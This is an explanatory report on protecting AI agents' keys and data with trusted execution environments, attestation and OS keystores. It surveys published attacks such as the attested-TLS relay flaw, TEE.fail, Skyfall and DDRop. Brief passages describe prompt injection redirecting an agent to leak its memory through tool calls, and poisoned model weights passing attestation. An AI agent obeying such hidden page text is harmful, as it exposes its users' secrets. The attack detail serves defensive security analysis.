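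To check a measurement, the phone needs the expected value from a source other than the host it is checking. For open-source software, that value can come from a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same bytes and therefore the same hash. This lets people match the measurement to source code they can read. Many builds aren't reproducible by default, because compilers and packaging tools insert details such as timestamps and file paths.

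A confidential virtual machine is harder to verify than an SGX enclave. The enclave is one program with one hash, while the virtual machine also contains firmware and an operating system, which may come from different suppliers and change with every update.

Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026) attributes the limited impact of TPMs to missing reference values. TPMs reached millions of business computers after Microsoft began using them for disk encryption in 2006, but nobody built a system for distributing the correct values at scale. The IETF has been developing a standard format for these values, and its ninth draft appeared in December 2025, but very few vendors publish the values. In the IDC survey mentioned earlier, 84% of respondents named validating attestation as a top challenge.

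Apple has gone further than most by publishing every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests, in a public log. Users' devices only communicate with servers whose measurements appear in the log. Researchers can inspect the builds, and Apple can't secretly serve one user a special version, though the log doesn't prove that a build is safe. Apple controls the servers, their software and the devices that check them, whereas the developer of a shopping agent on a rented machine controls only a small part of what the measurement covers.

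Even a correct list of values doesn't help if the policy built from it has gaps. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems published a critical advisory for Contrast, its product for running containers in confidential virtual machines, because the policies Contrast generated did not detect every substituted software image.

### The relay flaw in attested TLS

Many systems combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In a TLS handshake, the client picks a secret x and sends gˣ, the server picks a secret y and sends gʸ, and both compute the shared secret gˣʸ, from which they derive their encryption keys. The server also signs the handshake with its certificate's private key. "Attested TLS" adds the TEE's evidence, often inside the certificate.

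The evidence has to come from the machine at the other end of that connection. Otherwise an attacker can pass off another machine's evidence as its own, a danger described in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018). Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, worked with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet to test the usual protections using ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks.

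*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) examined seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a TLS connection during the handshake. Four each used a single value: the client's ordinary TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or an "early exporter", which TLS derives near the start of the handshake. The other three combined these values. None of the seven prevented relay attacks, and none even linked the evidence to the Diffie-Hellman shared secret, gˣʸ, which was the weakest of the three levels of binding tested.

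Cocos AI, for example, used the combination of attestation nonce and public key. When the phone tries to connect to the shopping agent, the host intercepts the connection and forwards the phone's nonce to the real agent. The agent generates its TLS key pair and returns genuine evidence containing the nonce and the public key. If the host has obtained the matching private key, it can itself complete the handshake with the phone, using its own y. The phone then finds the right measurement, nonce and public key, so it sends the payment key to the host.

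The attack depends on that condition. Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the finding but replied that their protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE. Sardar answers that attestation then adds little, because the whole protocol depends on one key staying secret. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself.

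Anjuna is right about that, and some of the headlines were exaggerated. An attacker who can read all of the TEE's memory doesn't need a relay, since they can copy the payment key when it arrives. The flaw matters most when only the TLS key leaks, for instance because of poor random numbers. These protocols did not protect the connection in that case, as a well-designed protocol would.

### How the affected projects and the IETF responded

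The team first notified a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem in February 2026, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The US vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel hardware. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes the replacement in version 0.9.0, which can use exported authenticators, a TLS feature for proving an identity inside an existing connection.

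Other projects followed over the summer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable prototype in July, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast a week later. Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable, along with Private Processing, Meta's system for handling AI requests from WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Private Processing in 2025 without finding the relay attack, but had not used formal methods.

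Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because its severity score is higher than those of several hardware attacks. That comparison is weak because two of the best-known hardware attacks in their table, TEE.fail and Wiretap.fail, have no score, since they never received a CVE.

The IETF already had a working group on the subject, called SEAT. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for evidence tied to each TLS connection and for formal analysis alongside the specification. It also forbids changes to TLS's existing messages or key derivation. This rules out the team's repair for attestation during the handshake, which modifies one of those messages.

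Sardar instead favours attestation after the handshake, and co-wrote one such proposal. The two sides set up an ordinary TLS connection, then the server sends evidence tied to that connection's keys. A host that relays evidence has one connection with the phone and another with the agent, so the keys don't match. The client must check the evidence before sending anything sensitive. The server can also attest again later in a long session, which is useful for agents. Yaroslav Rosomakho, who co-chairs SEAT but was commenting as an individual, objected that a delay after the connection opens can disrupt streaming applications more than a slow handshake would.

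The rival "early attestation" draft keeps evidence in the handshake and adds later checks. Sardar and colleagues argue that its first step still allows relay attacks because it includes no secret shared by both sides. At the March 2026 meeting, only 7 of the 26 people who answered a poll had read the latest version, according to the minutes (IETF, *SEAT Working Group meeting*).

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents another approach, TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's gʸ into the evidence. The phone hashes the gʸ it received and checks that the two hashes match. A host that substitutes its own value fails this check even if it has stolen the certificate's private key, and a host that forwards the genuine value cannot compute gˣʸ without y. For this to work, TLSLatch must attest only values from connections that end inside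 the TEE.

### Chains of agents

Agents often delegate work to other agents. For example, the shopping agent might ask a price-comparison agent for offers, and that agent might ask a merchant's agent what is in stock. The phone has verified the shopping agent's TEE, but this gives it no evidence about the other two. Forough and colleagues stress that protecting one component doesn't protect the rest of a pipeline, and they list "compound attestation" for chains of agents as an open problem.

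The shopping agent can verify the comparison agent, but the phone can't simply rely on that verification. The shopping agent might accept any genuine TEE, while the phone's owner would want a particular version of the software. The comparison agent's evidence was also produced for the shopping agent's nonce, so the phone can't tell whether the evidence is fresh. Even if the comparison agent runs exactly the code it should, a web page may have misled it.

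One solution is for every agent to return its own evidence to the phone. Each report would need to cover a value derived from the phone's original nonce and a hash of the task, so that nobody could insert a report from a different job. Each agent would also sign its result with the key named in its report. But the phone would need reference values for software from several companies, and such values are scarce even for one machine.

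It would also take time. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems made preliminary measurements for Sardar's draft. On Intel TDX, setting up a connection and producing evidence took a median of 1,020 milliseconds, and checking the evidence took another 340. At that speed, verifying three agents one after another would take about four seconds. AMD's hardware needed only 140 milliseconds to set up a connection and produce evidence.

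For short chains, putting the rules for choosing partners in the shopping agent's measured code is probably more practical. An ordinary program, outside the language model's control, would check each partner's evidence against a fixed list and send work only to partners that match. The phone could then verify the shopping agent and its list together. The phone would still have to trust whoever maintains the list, and a partner that uses an unprotected tool could still pass on a false answer.

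## How do operating-system keystores hold and use keys?

The phone in the earlier example can't run its agents in a TEE, but a small program in its secure hardware can hold their keys and sign on request. The main question is how the keystore determines which requests to accept. Android is a good place to start because its keystore code is public.

### One signing request on Android

Suppose the shopping agent is an ordinary Android app that needs the payment key to approve a purchase. The Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's source code, documents the components that handle the request:

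1. The app calls a keystore library in its own process and supplies the key's name, "payment", and the message to sign.
2. The library forwards the request to the keystore daemon, a system service, through Binder, Android's channel for messages between processes. Binder tells the daemon the app's user ID (UID), a number that Android normally assigns separately to each app. The app cannot choose it.
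3. The daemon looks for "payment" among the keys that belong to that UID. It finds a key blob, which is an encrypted copy of the key that the daemon can store but not read.
4. The daemon passes the blob and the message to KeyMint, a program that usually runs in TrustZone's secure world.
5. KeyMint decrypts the blob, checks that the key's rules allow this operation, and signs the message.
6. The signature returns to the app by the same route.

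The plaintext key never enters the memory of the app or of Android. Malware that controls the whole operating system could copy the encrypted key blob, but no other phone could decrypt it.

Ordinary software still identifies the app making each request. KeyMint relies on the daemon to do this, and the daemon relies on the kernel. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), a white paper on identity documents stored on phones, acknowledges that the link between a key and its app is only as secure as the operating system. An intruder who controls the kernel can therefore submit the payment blob with a message of their own and get a valid signature, unless the key requires the user's fingerprint or PIN.

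### Key blobs and key handles

Secure hardware has little storage, so keystores use encrypted blobs to hold keys outside it. KeyMint can protect any number of keys with one permanent secret, provided Android stores the blobs.

Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022), in *Trust Dies in Darkness*, reverse-engineered how several Samsung phones did this. Each phone has a 256-bit root key, R, which only the hardware's cryptographic engine can read. For each blob, the phone mixes R with a value called a salt to derive a wrapping key, W, and then encrypts the private key, d, and its parameters:

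W = KDF(R, salt)

blob = Encrypt_W(d, parameters)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that produces one key from another. Since R differs between phones, a blob from one phone is useless on another.

Android also ties keys to the state of the phone. If someone unlocks the phone and installs a different operating system, the old keys stop working. After a security update, the phone upgrades each key to the new version before using it and invalidates the previous key blob. An attacker who then reinstalls an older system with a known flaw can't use the upgraded keys.

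The app refers to its key by a handle, such as the name "payment" or a number that Android assigns when it loads the key. Leaking a handle is much less dangerous than leaking a bearer token. If the coding agent is a separate app and learns the payment key's number, the daemon still checks the agent's UID and refuses the request.

### Which rules can a key carry?

To limit misuse, Android lets an app attach key authorisations when it creates a key, which are rules about who may use the key, for which operation and under what conditions. According to the Android Open Source Project, KeyMint seals these rules into the key blob, and changing them later makes the key unusable.

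| Authorisation | Example for the payment key | Where the check usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | May sign but not decrypt | KeyMint |
| Digest | Must hash messages with SHA-256 before signing | KeyMint |
| User authentication | Needs a fingerprint or PIN first | KeyMint, with proof from another secure program |
| Expiry | Stops signing after 31 December | Keystore daemon |

Restricting what a key can be used for prevents some attacks. In RSA, an older signature system that is still common, decrypting a message and signing one use the same calculation. An attacker who can have arbitrary data decrypted with a key could use this to forge signatures, so a signing key shouldn't also be usable for decryption.

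Android's keystore daemon enforces a key's expiry date because the secure world typically has no trusted clock and would have to take the time from Android. This stops an app from using an expired key by mistake, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the daemon. Android keeps separate lists of the rules that hardware and software enforce, so a developer can check which one enforces a given rule.

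User authentication is the strongest of these rules against misuse. When the user touches the fingerprint sensor, a separate program in the TEE compares the print and issues an authentication token. The token carries a code that only the phone's secure components can compute, so Android can deliver the token to KeyMint but cannot forge one. A PIN is less secure because the user types it into a screen that Android controls. Google concedes that a compromised system could record the PIN and enter it again later.

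A developer can require authentication for every signature or allow a period during which one fingerprint is enough. During that period, the app can sign any number of messages, including ones the user never saw.

None of these authorisations covers what a message means. KeyMint can check that the payment key is allowed to sign and that the hash is SHA-256, but it doesn't interpret the bytes it signs, so it can't check whether a purchase is for 119 euros or 11,900 euros.

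### StrongBox and key attestation

TrustZone shares the main processor with Android. For more protection, an app can ask for StrongBox, a version of KeyMint that runs on a separate secure chip or an isolated part of the main one. The Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials* requires StrongBox to have its own processor core and to share no cache or main memory with the main processor. This removes many ways to spy on the key through shared hardware. StrongBox must also resist physical tampering.

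The extra protection makes StrongBox slow. In *KeyDroid*, Blessing, Anderson and Beresford (2025) found that StrongBox on Google's Pixel 8 took over nine seconds to generate a key pair and about three seconds to encrypt one mebibyte of data. The delay may be acceptable for a payment key, because an agent rarely creates signing keys and the messages it signs are short.

An app can request key attestation to show a remote party how a key is protected. The remote party sends a random challenge, and KeyMint returns a certificate containing the challenge, the public key and a description of the key. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, the description includes where the key is held (software, a TEE or StrongBox), which of its rules hardware enforces and which software enforces, and whether the phone started a verified operating system. A payment provider could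 refuse any key that isn't in hardware or that can be used without a fingerprint.

This attestation covers less than that of a confidential virtual machine. The certificate can name the app that owns the key and the developer who signed the app, but Android supplies that information, and KeyMint doesn't measure the app's running code. If the shopping agent loads a poisoned tool after installation, its key certificate will look the same as before.

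### How can one app let another use its key?

Android normally limits a key to the app that created it. That app can grant another app access, identifying it by its UID. The daemon returns a grant number, which the second app uses as its handle to the key. A third app that discovers the number can't use it to access the key.

Grants existed inside Android for years before Google opened them to ordinary apps in Android 16 (API level 36). Android Developers' *KeyStoreManager* documents the public method, `grantKeyAccess`. The key's owner supplies the key's name and the UID of the app receiving access. The grant survives restarts and lasts until the owner revokes it or the key no longer exists.

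Granting access to a key lets two apps use it without either holding a copy, which is an advantage over sharing a file. But the public method for granting access has no field for a purpose, spending limit, task or end date. If the shopping agent grants a separate checkout app access to its payment key for one purchase, the checkout app can keep requesting signatures until the shopping agent revokes the grant. The key's own rules still apply equally to both apps.

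Android's system components have finer control over keys, which they can share through namespaces. For example, a system policy can let the Wi-Fi service read the details of a particular key and use it, but do nothing else with it. Keys that apps create can't be placed in these shared namespaces.

The grant code has also needed correction. OmniROM's *Don't allow a non-owner to grant access to APP key*, a change in a community version of Android, adds a check that the app making a grant owns the key. The earlier permission check covered the caller's general privileges but didn't compare its UID with the key owner's. The change record mentions no attack. KeyMint would have had no way to detect an improper grant, so preventing one depended on a few lines of ordinary software.

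### Apple, Windows, Linux and PKCS#11

Other keystores differ mainly in where they use the key and how they identify the caller.

Apple's Keychain stores passwords, tokens and keys. A system service checks an app's entitlements, which are permissions sealed into its signed code, and returns only the items those entitlements cover. Apps from one developer can share items by declaring a common access group. Apps receive passwords and tokens in plaintext, but never keys created in the Secure Enclave.

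Macs also have an older type of keychain that lists the programs allowed to use each item. Many coding agents are scripts that run inside a general program such as Python or Node.js. If the user allows Python to use a key, the keychain can't distinguish one Python agent from another.

Windows can create keys in the computer's TPM, the security chip that also records measurements at startup. The TPM encrypts the private key, Windows stores the encrypted key on disk, and the TPM loads it again to sign. Windows controls access to keys mainly by user account, so ordinary desktop programs running under the same account can generally open the same keys, although a key can also require a PIN. Windows separates apps more strongly when it runs them in isolated containers, but agents that need a shell and the user's files seldom run that way.

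GNOME Keyring and other password stores on Linux desktops share a common interface called the Secret Service. It returns the stored secret itself, so a signing key ends up in the memory of the program that uses it. The store is encrypted while locked, but after it unlocks at login, any program that can reach it over the user's message bus can usually read everything in it. GNOME's developers regard this as intended and expect users to keep untrusted programs off the bus. A sandbox can keep them off, but agents inside the same sandbox would share whatever access the sandbox has.

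PKCS#11 is a standard programming interface for smart cards, USB security keys and the larger hardware security modules that banks use. A program opens a session, logs in with a PIN, and receives handles for the keys on the device (called a token). Each key has attributes, such as whether it can be used to sign and whether it may leave the token. The PIN identifies a role rather than a program, so any agent with the PIN has the same access. A login also covers every session that a process has open with the token, so two agents in the same process share it. Known attacks on PKCS#11 extract keys by combining permitted commands.

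| Keystore | Where the key is during use | What identifies the caller | Are two agents under one user account told apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android Keystore | TEE or StrongBox; software on some devices | The app's UID | Yes, if they are separate apps |
| Apple Secure Enclave | Secure Enclave | The app's signed entitlements | Yes, if they are separately signed apps without a shared access group |
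| Windows with a TPM | TPM | Mainly the user account | Usually not |
| Linux Secret Service | The requesting program's memory | Access to the user's message bus | Usually not |
| PKCS#11 hardware token | The token | A PIN | Not if both have the PIN |

Phones are therefore ahead of desktop computers here, because their makers assumed from the start that a user's apps might be hostile to one another. Desktop systems mostly treat a program as acting for whoever started it. That assumption was already unreliable for downloaded software, and it is even less reliable for agents, which most people run on desktops and servers.

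### How do apps use the Android Keystore?

A keystore helps only if developers use it. Blessing and colleagues collected 490,119 free Android apps with at least 10,000 downloads each and searched their code for calls to the Keystore. They compared the results with the labels where developers declare what data their apps collect.

Of the 159,241 apps whose developers reported collecting sensitive data, 56.3% contained no reference to the Keystore, and only about 5% referred to StrongBox. Fewer apps may protect sensitive data with the Keystore than these figures suggest, because an app can contain a Keystore call that never runs or that protects something trivial. Among the calls that set up keys, 94.7% were in third-party code, so many developers may not know that their app uses secure hardware.

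Some of the apps in the 56.3% figure may not need the Keystore. An app can collect health data and send it straight to a server without keeping a long-term key on the phone. An agent that signs payments does need a long-term key, and should keep it in the Keystore. But its developer has to request the Keystore explicitly, because Android's general cryptography libraries still use software keys by default.

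Apps mostly use the Keystore for encryption. Of the keys whose purpose the researchers could determine, about 92% were only for encryption and decryption, and under 6% were for signing or checking message authentication codes. Encryption is a sensible way to protect a bearer token on disk, but it doesn't protect the token while an agent is using it.

Few developers used the rules that limit misuse of keys. In the preprint, Blessing and colleagues found that only 15.84% of keys required the user to authenticate, and 0.98% came with an attestation certificate. When keys stayed usable for a set period after authentication, that period was most often five seconds. A program can request many signatures in that time.

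Android also offers a confirmation feature that shows the user a message and certifies that the user approved it. This is closer to what a payment requires than a fingerprint alone, because it ties the approval to specific text. The researchers could read the setting in only 26 calls to this feature, and 24 of those calls turned confirmation off.

### Flaws in Huawei's and Samsung's keystores

Phone makers write much of the software behind the Android Keystore, and some have made serious mistakes. In the two best-documented cases, both now past, the hardware isolation worked but the software inside it exposed the keys.

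In *Unearthing the TrustedCore* (2020), Busch, Westphal and Müller examined the TEE that Huawei had used on its phones for several years. The TEE's keystore encrypted key blobs with a constant written into the program, instead of the per-phone secret that the design calls for. They extracted the keystore program from 73 firmware images, dating from July 2015 to April 2018, and found a constant key in every one. Anyone who recovered the constant could decrypt blobs copied from other phones that ran the same program.

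This also weakened disk encryption. Normally, an attacker has to guess the user's PIN on the phone, where the secure world slows repeated attempts. With the constant key, an attacker could copy the encrypted data and try PINs on a fast computer. The researchers also found a memory bug that let them run their own code in the secure world and take over the rest of it. Huawei told them that updates in November 2019 and January 2020 had fixed all the flaws, and its newer phones use a different TEE.

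Samsung's phones did have a unique root key, but Shakevsky and colleagues found a flaw in how they encrypted the blobs. Samsung used AES-GCM, which generates a stream of pseudorandom bits, S, from a key and a number called an initialisation vector (IV). It then combines S with the plaintext bit by bit. Reusing an IV with the same key produces the same S. For two private keys d₁ and d₂,

c₁ = d₁ ⊕ S and c₂ = d₂ ⊕ S, so d₁ = c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ d₂

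where c₁ and c₂ are the encrypted versions. Samsung's Keymaster, the predecessor of KeyMint, let the caller choose the IV. An attacker with high privileges on the phone could import a key they already knew, d₂, using the same IV and salt as the victim's blob. The formula then gave them the victim's key.

The Galaxy S9 was directly vulnerable. The S10, S20 and S21 added fresh randomness to each wrapping key, which should have stopped the attack, but they still supported the old blob format and an attacker could make them use it. Shakevsky and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected about 100 million devices, and used it to bypass a website's hardware-backed login. Samsung removed the option to choose the IV in August 2021 and dropped the old blob format from the newer phones in October.

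Both attacks needed privileges that an ordinary app lacks and that an attacker would get by first breaking into Android. A hardware keystore is supposed to protect keys even after such a break-in.

### What do newer tests find?

*DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from phones in ordinary use. Google had phones run short cryptographic tests during routine device checks, and collected 1.5 trillion samples from roughly 600 million devices over two months in 2024. The tests used fresh or specially imported keys, never users' own.

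Nearly all devices without StrongBox had a TEE, and once the researchers set aside groups with obvious bugs, most signing and encryption operations failed less than once in 100,000 attempts. StrongBox was available on only 8.7% of premium devices, 7.2% of mid-range ones and 0.2% of cheap ones. By contrast, Blessing and colleagues cite an estimate that 45% of Android devices had some form of secure element as of 2023. Part of the gap may come from phones that have a secure chip but don't offer it to apps through StrongBox.

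About 468,000 of 213 billion signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used signature method, did not verify, or roughly one in 455,000. Nearly two thirds of the invalid signatures contained blocks of zeros, a pattern the researchers traced to 16 chipsets from Unisoc, which confirmed a vulnerability (CVE-2025-31719). For a shopping agent, an invalid signature would most likely lead to a rejected payment.

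Weak random numbers are more dangerous because they can reveal the key. ECDSA needs a new secret random number, k, for every signature. If h is the message's hash, d the private key, n a public constant and r a public value computed from k, then the other half of the signature is

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

An attacker who can predict k therefore needs only one signature and no access to the phone. Even slight patterns in k can be enough if the attacker collects many signatures. Moghimi and colleagues found suspicious patterns on 20 of the 434 chipsets they tested for this, mostly older models. Failing a statistical test doesn't prove that an attacker could recover a key, and some of the failures involved software keys. But an agent signs far more often than a person does, and strangers receive the signatures,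 so if the generator were weak, an attacker could collect more signatures to analyze.

The same study shows that an app can't assume a phone supports the features its Android version is supposed to include. Almost 31% of attempts at key agreement, in which two parties derive a shared secret, ended in an error. Many phones had never implemented the feature properly.

### Apps and users, but not agents

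These flaws are fixable. Misuse is a harder problem, because none of the keystores has a concept of an agent.

If the coding agent and the shopping agent run inside one Android app, they share a UID, so the keystore daemon accepts requests for the payment key from either of them. Installing the agents as separate apps prevents this, but they then no longer share a sandbox.

The keystore can't always distinguish agents, even when they run as separate apps. In the earlier example, the coding agent signs commits through an MCP tool. If the tool's server is a third app that owns the commit key, the daemon receives the server's UID with every request, so only the server can distinguish the agents that call the tool.

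Separating keys by app also doesn't separate an agent's different jobs. The shopping agent uses one key for its A2A card and another for AP2 payments, and both belong to the same UID. The keystore can't identify which protocol a message comes from, so it will sign an AP2 mandate with the card key if the agent requests it, which can cause conflicts between protocols. It also can't identify the task, so it would sign for the worse pair of running shoes in the earlier example.

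When an Android system component creates a key, it can attach a secret string that every later request for that key must repeat. Giving two agents in one app different strings could in principle help a little to keep their keys separate, but Android doesn't expose this feature to apps, and a tool that could read an agent's memory could copy its string anyway.

Google's white paper mentions autonomous agents, argues that users need a guarantee that software can't silently act for them, and proposes tying signatures to explicit human confirmation. That suits an identity card, which people show a few times a month, but a key that needs a fingerprint can't sign an AP2 purchase made while the owner is asleep.

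## What do TEEs fail to guarantee, and how have they been broken?

TEEs weren't designed to prevent some dangers to an agent, such as a misleading web page or an operator who switches the machine off. Researchers have also broken protections that TEEs are supposed to provide, and several of those attacks date from the second half of 2026. The difference matters to anyone who gives an agent a key, because an update can sometimes repair a broken protection but can't add one that the design never had.

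### What TEEs never promised

The host controls scheduling, so no TEE can guarantee availability. Forough and colleagues point out that an operator can also slow the processor or delay the service that checks attestation reports. If the shopping agent has to attest before it receives its payment key, such a delay could make it miss a sale.

A TEE also doesn't check whether an agent's inputs are true. Attestation can show which program sent an answer, but a price-comparison agent running the expected code will still repeat a false price from a web page. Similarly, if someone poisoned a model's weights during training, the TEE measures and runs the poisoned model, and the attestation report looks normal.

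Protection ends when data leaves the TEE. Once the shopping agent sends a delivery address to a merchant, the merchant's systems determine who can read it. Bearer tokens also leave the TEE every time an agent uses them.

Prompt injection can leak an agent's secrets without defeating the hardware. Programmers decide in advance which other services an ordinary web service can call, but an agent's language model chooses while it reads, so hidden text on a product page can redirect it without breaking any access check. The TEE keeps the agent's memory secret from the host, but an agent redirected this way can send the contents of that memory to an attacker through a normal tool call.

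Delegation makes this harder to control. When one agent hands a job to another, the limits the user set often exist only as text in the conversation, which any agent in the chain can misread or change. According to Forough and colleagues, no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within the user's original permission. AP2's signed mandates are meant to provide such proof for purchases.

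### Which attackers does a TEE address?

Forough and colleagues divide attackers into four classes.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What a TEE contributes |
|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Text the agent reads, such as web pages and tool results | Very little against misleading text |
| Compromised co-tenant | Another workload on the same physical machine | Blocks direct reads of memory, but some indirect leaks remain |
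| Malicious infrastructure operator | The hypervisor, management systems, storage and hardware configuration | Keeps memory secret and lets customers check what code is running |
| Compromised agent | One member of a group of agents | Identifies the software an agent started with, but not whether the agent is honest |

The operator is the hostile host described earlier, and a compromised agent can be a hostile neighbour. The external attacker writes the text that misleads an otherwise honest agent. The co-tenant is a new case, for example another customer who rents a virtual machine on the same server but does not control the hypervisor. Forough and colleagues cite the example of LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one tenant reconstruct another's conversation with a language model from data left in shared GPU memory.

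They list the classes in order of increasing strength, but a TEE's usefulness doesn't follow that order. It helps most against the operator, whom TEEs were built to keep out, and least against the external attacker. The external attacker is probably also the most common, because anyone can publish a web page but very few people control a cloud company's hypervisor.

Even the protection against operators holds only if the hardware works as specified, the measured code is the code the customer meant to trust, the cryptography holds, and the customer's software checks the evidence properly. The relay flaw in attested TLS affected the connection to a TEE. The attacks below are more serious because they undermine the assumption that the hardware works.

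### How secrets leak through side channels

A side channel is an indirect effect of a computation, such as its timing or its use of memory, that reveals something about the data. For example, if a signing routine does an extra multiplication whenever a bit of the key is 1, someone who can time the routine precisely could work out the key without reading it.

A hostile host can observe such effects because it manages the memory. It can mark a page as absent and wait for the program in the TEE to access it. The resulting fault reveals which page the program tried to use, but not its contents. If the program uses one page for approved sellers and another for blocked ones, the host learns which kind of seller the agent was looking up.

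Chip makers leave much of the defence to software developers. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) recommends constant-time algorithms, which perform the same steps whatever the secret is, and advises against letting a secret determine which data a program accesses. This is practical for a short signing routine, and good cryptographic libraries already do it. It is much harder for a whole agent, which runs a browser, a shell and many libraries written without hostile hosts in mind. Forough and colleagues list leakage during a language model's text generation as an open problem.

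### TEE.fail: extracting an attestation key

Current server TEEs encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) exploited this by recording the encrypted traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable setup.

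The researchers tested servers with Intel fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and AMD Zen 5 processors. On the Intel machines, they targeted an Intel-written enclave that holds a certification key. The machine uses this key to certify the attestation keys that sign its reports.

The attack makes use of the secret random number, k, in every ECDSA signature. As described earlier, anyone who learns k can calculate the private key from a single signature. The signing program splits k into short chunks, and for each chunk kⱼ it fetches an entry from a table T of precomputed values:

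R = T[kⱼ]

The researchers couldn't decrypt R, but they built a dictionary matching ciphertexts to the table's entries. Each time R's ciphertext appeared in the memory traffic, they looked it up and learned another chunk of k. They recovered the key from a single signing operation.

Anyone with the certification key could create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. The forged reports passed the usual checks because the key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

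The attackers recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 server, though they didn't extract AMD's attestation key. The virtual machine was running a constant-time ECDSA routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Constant-time code hides which address a program reads, but the attackers recognised the value itself. AMD's newer "ciphertext hiding" feature didn't prevent the attack because it stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but not a board attached to the memory module. A shopping agent that signed payments with ECDSA on such a server could have its key stolen in the same way.

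Neither Intel nor AMD has offered a fix. Intel indicated to the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's low-level instructions, can't alter the memory encryption in existing chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

WireTap, disclosed a few weeks earlier, used a similar interposer to extract a signing key from Intel SGX. It only worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, as SecurityWeek noted, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory that TDX servers use. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15 minutes.

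### Skyfall: reading a virtual machine's registers

Skyfall, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, also breaks secrecy but needs no physical access. The attacker only has to control the hypervisor of an AMD server.

The attack exploits a shortcut in the processor's cache. Data can be in any of several slots, and checking all of them takes time, so the processor predicts the slot from a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterwards. *SKYFALL* describes how an attacker can choose an address whose hash matches that of protected data, so that the processor briefly works with the protected data before the full check detects the mismatch. The attacker then recovers the data from small timing differences.

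The hypervisor gets useful data into the cache by deliberately making a confidential virtual machine fail to start. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the processor has already loaded some of the machine's saved registers by then, and the usual cleanup doesn't happen. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. A host with the disk key could read everything the agent had stored.

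That test was easier than a real attack would be because the researchers had changed the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the disk key was in the registers. They say an attacker could instead use SEV-Step, a known technique for running a virtual machine one step at a time, and wait for the key to appear. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August, and planned to send the accompanying platform firmware to server makers in November. Cloud customers can't install either update themselves, so they depend on the operator to install them and on attestation to show that it has.

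### DDRop: making a server use old data

Chips without freshness protection depend on access control to stop a hypervisor from putting old data back into a TEE's memory. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, gets around this by using an interposer to make the memory module discard a write, so the processor later reads the old value as if it were the new one. The access checks don't stop the attack because it involves no forbidden write, and the old ciphertext decrypts correctly. In principle, an attacker could restore the shopping agent's spent budget by dropping the write that records a purchase.

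*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used the interposer for a more serious attack on Intel's TDX. When the TDX module sets up new page tables for a virtual machine, it first fills them with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the tables keep entries that the attacker prepared in advance, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then access any physical address on the server.

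This let the researchers forge an attestation. They started their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor, and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The genuine TDX module then signed a report containing the false measurement, using the genuine key. The key never left the hardware, whereas TEE.fail depends on stealing one.

The researchers also read another customer's virtual machine by switching on its debug mode. The attacker can only scramble the encrypted setting, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success. Once debugging is on, the hypervisor can copy the memory in plaintext and then restore the original setting, so the victim's attestation status remains normal. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode prevents the debug attack but not the forged measurement, because in that case the attacker's machine alters data encrypted with its own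 key.

The parts for one interposer cost $159, excluding development work and assembly. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it and must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. DDRop affects TDX, the newer SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers, although the forged measurement was specific to TDX. The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies had already excluded attacks on the memory bus from their threat models when TEE.fail appeared.

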